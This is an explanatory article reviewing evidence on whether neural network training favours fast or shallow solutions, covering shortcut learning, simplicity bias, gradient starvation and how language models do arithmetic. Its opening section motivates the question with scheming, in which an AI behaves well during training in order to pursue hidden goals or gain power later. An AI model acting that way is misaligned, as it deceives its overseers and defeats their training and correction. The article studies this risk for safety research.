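# Does neural network training favour fast or shallow solutions? The evidence

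## What would a bias toward fast or shallow solutions be?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The trained network has one way of producing correct outputs, but usually many others would have fitted the training data just as well. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes training pick one of these solutions over the others. Some suspect that part of this bias is toward solutions that take few steps or little computation. This is hard to test, partly because people use "fast", "shallow" and "simple" for several different quantities, and a solution can do well on one and badly on another.

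AI safety researchers took up the question because of a worry about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training as a strategy to gain power or pursue hidden goals later. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) and Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) both point out that a scheming model has to do extra reasoning. Besides doing the task itself, it must work out that good behaviour now will serve its goal later. If training penalises extra computation, this reasoning puts the scheming model at a disadvantage.

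### How gradient descent trains a layered network

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. The network first turns each token of the input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and every layer then reads these lists and adds something to them. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then takes the list at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix produces a score, called a logit, for each possible output. A higher logit means a higher probability for that output. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass.

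Training starts from random weights. It compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and measures the error as a single number, the loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. For each weight, the gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

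Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights at every step. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the whole objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms pull against each other even after every training answer is right, because larger logits make the correct answers more confident and so lower the cross-entropy, while the larger weights that produce them raise the penalty. The formula holds nothing else. Errors cost something and large weights cost something, but the number of steps a solution takes appears nowhere.

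### Why the data do not settle the solution

Even on a small task, many different functions can fit the training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the training set held 30% of them, about 3,800. A function that fits the training set perfectly can give any of 113 answers for each of the other 8,900 or so pairs. The number of such functions is therefore 113 multiplied by itself about 8,900 times, and only one of them is addition modulo 113. Networks can also compute that one function in different ways. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024),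 earlier researchers identified at least two algorithms for this task in trained networks, "clock" and "pizza", and found that one network can run several in parallel.

Something other than the data therefore determines which solution training finds. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with curve fitting. If the data points lie on a straight line, a polynomial with many terms can pass through all of them exactly with many different settings of its coefficients, most of which produce wild swings between the points. Adding a penalty that grows with the power of $x$ makes the fit a straight line, because the line uses only low-order terms, which are penalised least. Wilson calls this a soft bias, because every curve remains possible but some are penalised more than others. A hard restriction, such as allowing only low-order polynomials, would rule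 the other curves out. The distinction matters for speed. A network with twelve layers cannot run a computation that needs thirteen in a row, but this hard limit alone does not favour using three layers over twelve.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an inductive bias toward fast or shallow solutions can arise. Such a solution may improve performance by leaving more of the network free for other work, in which case the ordinary pressure to lower the loss already favours it. Or training may favour it even when performance is exactly equal. Hubinger gives an example of the second kind. A classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another could go by either colour or shape when the colours are swapped. Hubinger reports that it always goes by colour. This shows a bias, but not whether colour wins because it takes less computation to detect or for some unrelated reason.

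### Five quantities behind "fast", "shallow" and "simple"

**Serial depth** is the number of steps that must happen one after another. **Total compute** is the total number of operations. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so the total compute is 1,023. With enough processors, one can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, so the serial depth is 10. "Shallow" refers to depth. "Fast" can refer to either. When Hubinger defines a speed bias, he considers both how much computation an algorithm requires and how long it takes.

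Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use ideas from complexity theory to define serial depth exactly. They break a network's calculation into gates, each of which does one simple operation on at most two numbers, and count the gates along the longest path from input to output. The network's serial depth is the smallest such count over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. Finding that minimum is generally intractable, so they calculate an upper bound. For a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the bound is 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2 (a multiplication and a ReLU), the second 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of pairwise addition and a ReLU), and the output 3. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest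 to 11,662 for the largest. These are far higher than the number of layers because each layer contains many small steps.

**Description length** is the number of bits needed to write a solution down. Its purest form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the solution in some fixed programming language. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit, and Wilson uses limits of this kind to explain why very large networks can still generalise. Carlsmith notes that one could measure either how long the solution would be if rewritten as ordinary code or how many of the network's parameters it occupies, and the two measures need not agree.

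**Parameter norm** is often treated as a stand-in for simplicity, but a smaller weight can take more bits to describe. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares a weight of 0.1, which is 1/10, with a weight of 0.02234, which is smaller but needs a longer code because it is 1117/50,000. In principle, a network could pack a whole text into the digits of a single small weight while adding almost nothing to a penalty on size. Norm also doesn't measure the amount of computation. Varma and colleagues define the efficiency of a circuit (a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation) as how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm, which has nothing to do with running time.

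**Training steps** are the number of weight updates before the network reaches a solution. Unlike the other four quantities, this number cannot be determined from the finished solution alone, because it also depends on the path training takes from the starting weights.

### A table and an algorithm for the same sum

Addition modulo 113 has two obvious solutions. One is a lookup table with the answer for each of the 12,769 pairs. Each entry is one of 113 values and needs $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The other is the schoolbook algorithm, which adds the two numbers, compares the total with 113, and subtracts 113 if necessary. It can be written in twenty characters of Python, or 160 bits, not counting the bits needed to specify Python itself.

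| Quantity | Lookup table | Short algorithm | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | 1 step (read the entry) | 3 steps (add, compare, subtract) | table |
| Total compute, with every part running on every input | about 12,769 matches | 3 operations | algorithm |
| Description length | about 87,000 bits | about 160 bits | algorithm |
| Parameter norm for equal logits | grows with each memorised example | independent of the number of examples | table with few examples, algorithm with many |
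| Training steps | few | many | table |

A bias toward "fast" solutions would favour the table if fast means few steps in a row, and the algorithm if fast means few operations. A bias toward short descriptions would favour the algorithm, whose description is more than five hundred times shorter.

The last two rows rest on experiments with neural networks, which store a table less neatly than a computer does and did not learn the schoolbook method. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned a general solution that adds by combining rotations around a circle. They memorised the training examples in roughly the first 1,400 updates, then formed the general circuit by about update 9,400, well before the sudden rise in test accuracy known as grokking. Varma and colleagues argue that a memorising circuit's weight norm must grow with every extra example, while a general circuit already gets new examples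 right. The memorised solution should therefore have the smaller norm below some critical amount of data, and the general one above it.

The first row depends on counting a read from the lookup table as a single step. If the table is built from two-input gates, it has to pick one entry out of 12,769, and since the two numbers take seven bits each, this means fourteen rounds of two-way choices. The algorithm's three operations also break down into several rounds of gates, but the table may still have no advantage in depth, because modular addition is too easy a function for a table to save much. The saving becomes large when the natural algorithm is long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a table can compute any function of $n$ inputs in depth $n$, however many steps the usual method takes, but that the circuit's size grows exponentially with $n$. Their definition therefore admits only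 circuits of reasonable size, since otherwise almost every computation would count as shallow.

### Learned early and runs quickly

A network can learn one solution before another even if the first is no faster to run. The table came thousands of updates before the other solution, but both ran in the same one-layer transformer. Each used one forward pass through the same matrices, so they took the same time to run.

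A simulation by Varma and colleagues shows this more clearly. They replaced both solutions with fixed tables of outputs, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training set, and used gradient descent to learn only how strongly each table contributes. Each strength was the product of two numbers. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a low starting value makes the strength grow slowly. When they gave the correct table a low start, it began to matter only around step 2,500. When the two tables started level, the delay disappeared. Changing one starting value made a slow-learning solution quick to learn, without changing the computation needed to run either solution.

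The two properties may still go together in practice. The later stages of a multi-stage computation are of little use until the earlier ones work, so the gradients that would build any of them may be weak. If so, deep solutions would tend to be learned late. But the delay would come from how training builds them, and a single-stage solution could be just as slow to learn if its starting weights were unfavourable.

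### Every forward pass costs the same

In a standard transformer, the amount of computation in a forward pass depends on the number of layers, their width and the length of the text, and barely on how hard the input is. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the first matrix of the MLP has 128 × 512 entries, so every pass performs 65,536 multiplications there for each position, whether the network has memorised the answer or is computing it, and whether or not the numbers are zero. A solution that leaves half the layers idle saves no time. The training objective above assigns the same value to two solutions with identical outputs and the same parameter norm, even if one uses three layers and the other uses thirty. Training a network of fixed depth therefore doesn't directly penalise computation, and any pressure to use less of it must come from elsewhere.

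The most obvious source is the limit on layers and width. Hubinger calls speed in ordinary machine learning "more of a hard cap than a soft bias", since the size of the model determines how long it can compute. Developers know the cap before training begins. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate it from the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will be run. They find that across open-weight models it closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. The cap itself only rules out computations that don't fit in the network, but it can produce a milder pressure when many tasks compete for the same layers and neurons,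 because a solution that uses fewer of them leaves room for others. The strength of this competition depends on how crowded the network is, and a large network trained on a simple task may have none.

Weight decay might also favour shallow solutions. Extra components usually need extra weights, so a longer computation may carry a larger penalty. But depth can also let a network produce large logits with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay need not have this effect. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each neuron), multiplying all the weights by a positive factor $c$ multiplies the output by $c$ raised to the number of layers. Doubling every weight therefore makes the logits eight times larger in a three-layer network, but only twice as large in a one-layer network.

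A bias could also come from the dynamics of learning. Once a network has learned a solution that fits the training data, the loss is small, and so are the gradients that would build a different one. The first solution learned therefore has an advantage, at least until weight decay or further training reduces that advantage. If networks tend to learn shallow solutions first, the result would look exactly like a preference for shallow computation.

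When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each additional token takes another forward pass, so harder thinking does use more computation. Developers can also penalise length directly during training, which discourages extra passes but not extra work within each one.

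## Do networks choose shortcut features because they are cheap to compute?

Much of the evidence for a bias toward fast solutions comes from shortcuts, which are features or rules that work on the training data but fail when conditions change. According to *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli et al., 2023), the review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes them as features that work on standard benchmarks but fail on harder tests. Many shortcuts seem to need little computation, as when a network recognises a patch of fur instead of tracing an animal's outline. But these shortcuts also tend to be conspicuous, because they fill more of the image or appear in more of the examples, and a network with random weights may already respond to them. Experiments that vary these properties separately suggest that networks are more likely to use a feature if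 it needs less computation, but that they also come to rely on shortcuts that need no less computation than the alternative.

### Texture instead of shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and four convolutional networks on 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The networks had learned to label photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 gave it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks gave it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

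Texture is local, so a network can detect it without relating distant parts of the image. Geirhos and colleagues tested how well a network can do with local information alone, using BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that see the image only through small windows. With a window of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the full network. They also repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a random painting, which broke the link between texture and label. A BagNet trained and tested on the repainted images reached only 10.0%, while the full ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. On the pictures with conflicting cues, the retrained ResNet-50 gave the shape's label 81% of the time.

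Both versions of ResNet-50 had the same layers, so the network was able to compute shape all along, and it learned to do so once texture stopped predicting the label. The amount of computation needed therefore didn't prevent it from using shape, but this doesn't explain why it relied on texture when both cues worked. The figures describe convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so they are a poor guide to how much current vision models rely on texture.

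### Word overlap instead of grammar

Language models can learn a similar shortcut. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences and has to classify whether the first implies the second. In MultiNLI, the usual training set, sentences that share many words often do imply one another, so a model can score well by checking for overlap. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen released HANS, a test set of pairs on which this rule often fails. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives an example: if the judge and the president advised the scientist, it doesn't follow that the scientist advised the judge, although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. HANS targets three rules, under which a model answers "implies" when the second sentence reuses words from the first, copies an unbroken run of them, or copies a complete grammatical phrase. *Does Training on Synthetic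 Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) treats a low score on HANS as a sign that the model is probably using these rules.

BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from 2018, can rely heavily on the overlap rule. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with standard training scores 84.6% on ordinary MultiNLI questions but 52.4% on HANS, which has two possible answers. On the HANS pairs that share words but carry no implication, it scores 9.5%. A training method that automatically finds and discounts shortcuts raised the overall HANS score to 63.8% and the score on those pairs to 54.3%, though the latter varied by about 19 points between runs. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than a point. The network had 12 layers under both training methods, so, as with texture, it had the capacity to learn more than the shortcut.

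Gemma 3 1B, a small model Google released in 2025, still scores just above chance on HANS, at 52.3%, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Amplifying a few of its attention heads that help track grammatical dependencies raised the score only to 54.9%. But an overall score near chance can have causes other than word overlap, and a result from a model this small is weak evidence about frontier systems. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence that overlap still matters. On inference questions about metaphors, language models tended to do worse when the two sentences shared less wording. Accuracy was also lower for longer sentences, and the study did not vary length and overlap separately.

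### How many layers an answer takes

The most direct link between shortcuts and shallow computation comes from prediction depth, which estimates how many layers a network needs before its answer to a particular input is settled. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced the measure. At each layer, it finds the 30 training examples whose representations are most similar to the input's and takes their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label always matches the network's final answer.

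Clear images and easy datasets have low prediction depths. The average rises from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) to CIFAR-100 (colour photographs in 100 categories). Baldock and colleagues also found that networks usually learn examples with low prediction depth earlier in training. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds the measure into a tool for examining classifiers.

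Murali and colleagues used it to predict when a network would rely on a shortcut. They stacked two small images vertically and trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, to tell two classes apart. Either image alone was enough to determine the label. After training, they blanked out the top image, which served as the shortcut, and measured how well the network classified using only the bottom one.

| Top image (average prediction depth) | Bottom image (average prediction depth) | Accuracy with the top image blank |
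|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST characters (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST characters (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.78%, ± 20 |

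When the top image took more layers than the bottom one, the network hardly depended on it. In two of the three cases where the top image took fewer layers, accuracy fell to chance. In the third case, the white patch, which was the shallowest feature, the results varied widely between the four runs.

The same pattern appears in medical images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a clue to the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, to detect collapsed lungs. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. The average prediction depth was 53 layers with drains and 75 without.

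These results show that networks tend to pick the feature they can read out in fewer layers, but it is harder to conclude that they pick it for that reason. Prediction depth is the layer at which an answer becomes readable, and the network still runs the remaining layers. Prediction depth also depends on training. When Baldock and colleagues trained one network with very small steps and a loss that does not reward confidence, its representations separated the classes only in the last layers. The images were of the same kind as before, so the higher depth can't reflect extra work required by the task. In another test, on 100 images that were ambiguous without their labels, a vote at layer 4 was right for 98% and the full network for only 25%, because the later layers had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. And since low prediction depth goes with early learning, the stacked images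 can't show whether networks pick a feature because it needs few layers or because they learn it earlier.

### A simple feature against complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used artificial data to control how complex each feature was. Each example was a list of numbers, and each number was a feature that predicted the label perfectly on its own. One feature was linear, positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. The others were "slab" features, on which the classes alternated in bands, so a feature with five bands needed four cuts.

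Shah and colleagues trained networks, then shuffled the values of one kind of feature between examples to see whether the networks' answers changed. Shuffling all the slab features made no difference, while shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance. This held even with 249 slab features and only one linear feature. When they joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, the networks likewise relied entirely on the digits, although one of the architectures could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

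Networks relied on the linear feature even when it was less reliable. In one version, it predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each seven-band slab feature always did. Networks trained on all the features classified 94% to 95% of new examples correctly. With the linear feature removed, the same networks reached 100%.

Using the linear feature instead of a slab feature saved only a handful of units and at most one sequential step. A slab feature needs several hidden units to make its cuts, but these can work in parallel in one layer. The network given 249 slab features had one hidden layer of 2,000 units, which was plenty to compute them.

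A better explanation may be that gradient descent finds the linear feature more easily. Shah and colleagues prove their result for a three-band feature on which one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or 1. If the two outer bands are equally common, the feature's average is zero for both classes. A small change to the weights then reduces the loss by almost nothing using this feature, but can reduce it immediately using the linear one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note another limit in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, which is that "feature" has no general definition, so such experiments rely on partly artificial data.

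In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on 32-bit inputs that contained an easy feature and a hard one. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from the first 16 bits. The hard feature, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or, which is true when two values differ and which no linear layer can compute. This is one of the few designs in which the harder feature needs more steps in sequence. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's reliability was varied. A five-layer network preferred the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

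### The same computation with a larger signal

A network can also favour a feature that takes no less computation to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They gave each example two hidden values, spread each value across 100 input numbers along its own random direction, and multiplied one of the signals by a constant. Reading either value takes the same operations, a weighted sum of the inputs, whatever the constant.

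Hermann and colleagues found that when two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. If the size difference was large enough, networks relied too much on the larger feature even when it was less accurate than the smaller one. The study judged this against the best possible classifier for the data, so sensible use of two correlated features doesn't fully explain the result.

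For a wide ReLU network with two layers, they also derived an approximate rule. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the sizes of the two signals, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are numbers that grow with their reliability, the network is more sensitive to the first feature when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. By this rule, the network relies more on the less reliable feature once its signal is about 1.24 times as large as the other's. A network without the ReLU shows no such bias in the theory, and linear networks showed little in the experiments.

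Hermann and colleagues also found that networks with more layers had a stronger bias toward the shortcut when trained on the same data, with a signal ratio of 64 and reliabilities of 85% and 90%. If the bias came from a shortage of computation, extra layers should have weakened it.

The effect also appears in images. When one object was larger than another, ResNet-18 relied on the larger one even when its colour was the less reliable clue. Networks that sorted birds by type also relied on the background, and they did better on misleading pictures when Hermann and colleagues shrank the background, removed patches or removed its colour. These results suggest that networks rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds cover more pixels.

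Hermann and colleagues also passed one feature through extra random nonlinear layers before giving it to the network, which made that feature harder to recover. This increased the network's bias toward the other feature. Extra computation can therefore matter, but the added layers also make the feature less visible at the start of training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation.

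Reliability and availability are harder to separate outside artificial data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often. The measure also did not detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another shortcut.

### When one feature starves the others

Once a network can get the right answers from one feature, the gradient for learning a second becomes weak. This is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. With the cross-entropy loss and two classes, the gradient on an example's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start, when $p$ is about 0.5, the gradient is about 0.5. Once a shortcut has pushed $p$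 to 0.99, it is 0.01, so the example pushes the weights about fifty times less strongly. Complexity may also make learning uneven, since *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) attributes differences in accuracy between groups of data to how complex they are for the model, even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, tested whether weakening this effect would let a network learn the neglected feature. They used Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Because 25% of the labels were randomly flipped, a network that used only the digit's shape could reach at most 75% accuracy.

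Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the logits, which stops the network becoming very confident from colour alone and so keeps the gradient from vanishing. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The penalised network learned shape as well as colour.

This is good evidence that the amount of computation isn't the main cause in this case, because the penalty doesn't make shape any easier to compute. However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, as they did for the methods they compared it with, so the reported gain is optimistic.

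Gradient starvation doesn't determine which feature gets ahead. A feature could lead because it is larger, is more common or takes less computation, and starvation would then preserve that lead. Starvation also doesn't fully explain the results for Shah and colleagues' unreliable linear feature, which misclassified about 5% of examples. Those examples still produced strong gradients. The networks reached 98% to almost 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed near 95% on new data, so they seem to have memorised the leftover examples instead of learning the slab features that would have classified them correctly.

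### When the cheaper feature loses

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with bits, the network learned the exclusive-or when the easy feature was only weakly related to the label. So despite the preference for easy features, a network will learn the longer computation if doing so improves its answers enough.

Their experiment with images tests more directly whether networks favour features that take less computation. Each picture showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. A patch of at most 10 × 10 pixels was enough to identify the texture, while the shape filled a square of up to 128 × 128 pixels. If networks favoured features that need less combining of information across the image, they should have favoured texture, as they did on ImageNet. But when shape and texture predicted the label equally well, shape was much easier to read from the trained network's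 internal representations. Colour was in turn easier to read than shape.

The order matched how easily Hermann and Lampinen could decode each feature from the untrained network, with colour easiest, then shape, then texture. Random filters already respond differently to different colours and shapes, so training can strengthen existing signals. In this experiment, ease of decoding before training predicted the result better than the size of the region a feature needs. The evidence is still a correlation, because they didn't change how easy a feature was to decode at the start while keeping everything else the same. In the experiment with bits, the feature that is easier to decode before training also takes less computation, so that experiment can't separate the two explanations.

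Which features are easy also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task of classifying digits as even or odd, where even digits have a white patch in one bottom corner and odd digits have one in the other. A fully connected network can detect the patch's position directly, so it learns the shortcut and fails when the patch moves. A Deep Set network processes each piece of the image separately and combines the results without regard to order, so it can't distinguish the two corners and the patch does no harm.

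## Do language models do arithmetic by rules of thumb or by an algorithm?

Researchers can look inside a language model for its method of doing arithmetic because they already know the obvious candidates. A model could store the answers it saw in training, or it could carry out a short procedure such as column addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neither in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that models combine thousands of simple rules, each covering part of the inputs, and called this a "bag of heuristics". Other researchers examined some of the same models and described a more orderly method based on waves and rotations.

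### Finding the parts that do the arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four openly available models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. None had extra training on arithmetic. A typical prompt was "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Each answer fit in a single token, so the model had to produce it in one forward pass, with no written working. Llama3-8B, the main subject, got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of whole-number divisions and 84% of multiplications right.

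To find which parts of the model matter, the researchers used activation patching, which swaps the output of one component between two runs. They ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and saved the output of every component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of a single component with the saved one. If the component plays no part in the calculation, the model should still answer 158. If it matters, 158 should become less likely, and perhaps 38, the answer to the other sum, more likely. With $r$ for the right answer, $r'$ for the other sum's answer, $P$ for a probability before the swap and $P^*$ for one after it, the effect is

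$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1.$$

Suppose a swap cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3, a factor of 3, and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, a factor of 5. The effect is the average of the two factors minus 1, which is 3. A swap that changes nothing has an effect of 0.

The MLPs mattered most, and only a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) had a large effect. In Llama3-8B, one head copies the first number to the final position, another the operator and a third the second number. The MLPs from about layer 16 onward then produce the answer.

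Nikankin and colleagues checked this circuit with a score called faithfulness. They kept the circuit and replaced every other component's output with its average over all the arithmetic prompts, which removes whatever that output carried about the particular sum. They then divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. This ratio, $NL$, is 1 when the right answer wins. If $c$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component averaged, then

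$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}.$$

The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operations, where 0 means that it does no better than a model without information about the problem and 1 means that it does as well as the full model. This does not mean that it gets 96% of problems right, because a right answer with 96% of the top logit is still not the one chosen. The circuit included all the MLPs, so it wasn't small.

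In a separate test, Nikankin and colleagues narrowed the search to individual neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers between an MLP's two matrices. Its input weights determine which inputs activate it, and its output weights determine what it adds to the representation. They patched neurons one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effect in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total. These were enough for high faithfulness and correct answers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for one operation are specific to it, so each operation needs its own selection.

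### How the rules arrive at 158

The first MLP computes simple facts about each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy this information to the final position, where later neurons respond to patterns in it. One neuron in layer 24 activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. That doesn't determine any digit of the answer, but later neurons can use it.

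The table shows how a few rules could together pick out 158, which no single rule does. It uses a simplified case where each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number it covers. The first rule is the one in layer 24. The other two are examples of a type that responds to digit patterns, which Nikankin and colleagues found often.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Last digit 8 | Tens digit 5 | Total |
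|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the real model the amounts differ from neuron to neuron, and many more rules contribute.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by type of rule, including ranges, remainders, digit patterns and pairs of identical numbers. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated it most. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed some rule. The figure is a little generous, because the researchers derived the types by looking at the neurons and tried each type with many settings, which gave each neuron many chances to match.

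The stronger evidence comes from removing neurons. When the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by about 29 points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. The model still got many of the covered sums right because some neurons miss sums that their rule should cover, and because other rules still push toward the right answer. In a second test, the researchers removed neurons belonging to the rules that apply to one particular sum. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

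Llama3-8B does not seem to get sums wrong because too few of its rules cover them. In a comparison of 50 sums it got right with 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together added less to the right answer's logit. The difference and the sample were both small, but a procedure like column addition would fail differently, for instance by dropping a carry.

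The team also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, at intervals of 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of rule neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that were also in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the model had first used a different method and later switched to rules. Nor did it switch from rules to an algorithm, as small networks trained only on modular addition do. However, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right in this setting, so models that calculate well may develop differently.

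### Waves and rotations

A few months earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had found more regularity. They trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, further on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. At layers 20 to 30, its top prediction was often within 10 of the answer but rarely exact, and later layers corrected it.

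The corrections come from Fourier features, which are parts of the representation that rise and fall like waves as the number increases. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98, 118 and every other number ending in 8. A wave with period 2 peaks at every even number. Neither can identify 108 alone, but a long wave with a broad peak around 108 rules out the distant candidates. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the five strongest waves was enough to identify 108.

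Filtering the long waves out of the MLP outputs cut accuracy to 35.9%, and the model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Filtering the short waves out of the attention outputs cut accuracy to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6. So the MLPs mostly supply the answer's rough size, and attention mostly supplies its last digit.

The same network trained on addition from random weights had no such waves. It only approximated the answer, so it reached 94.44% accuracy and was often off by one when it erred. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen number representations from a model already trained on text. It had the same number of layers both times. The method it learned depended on the features available at the start, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with images.

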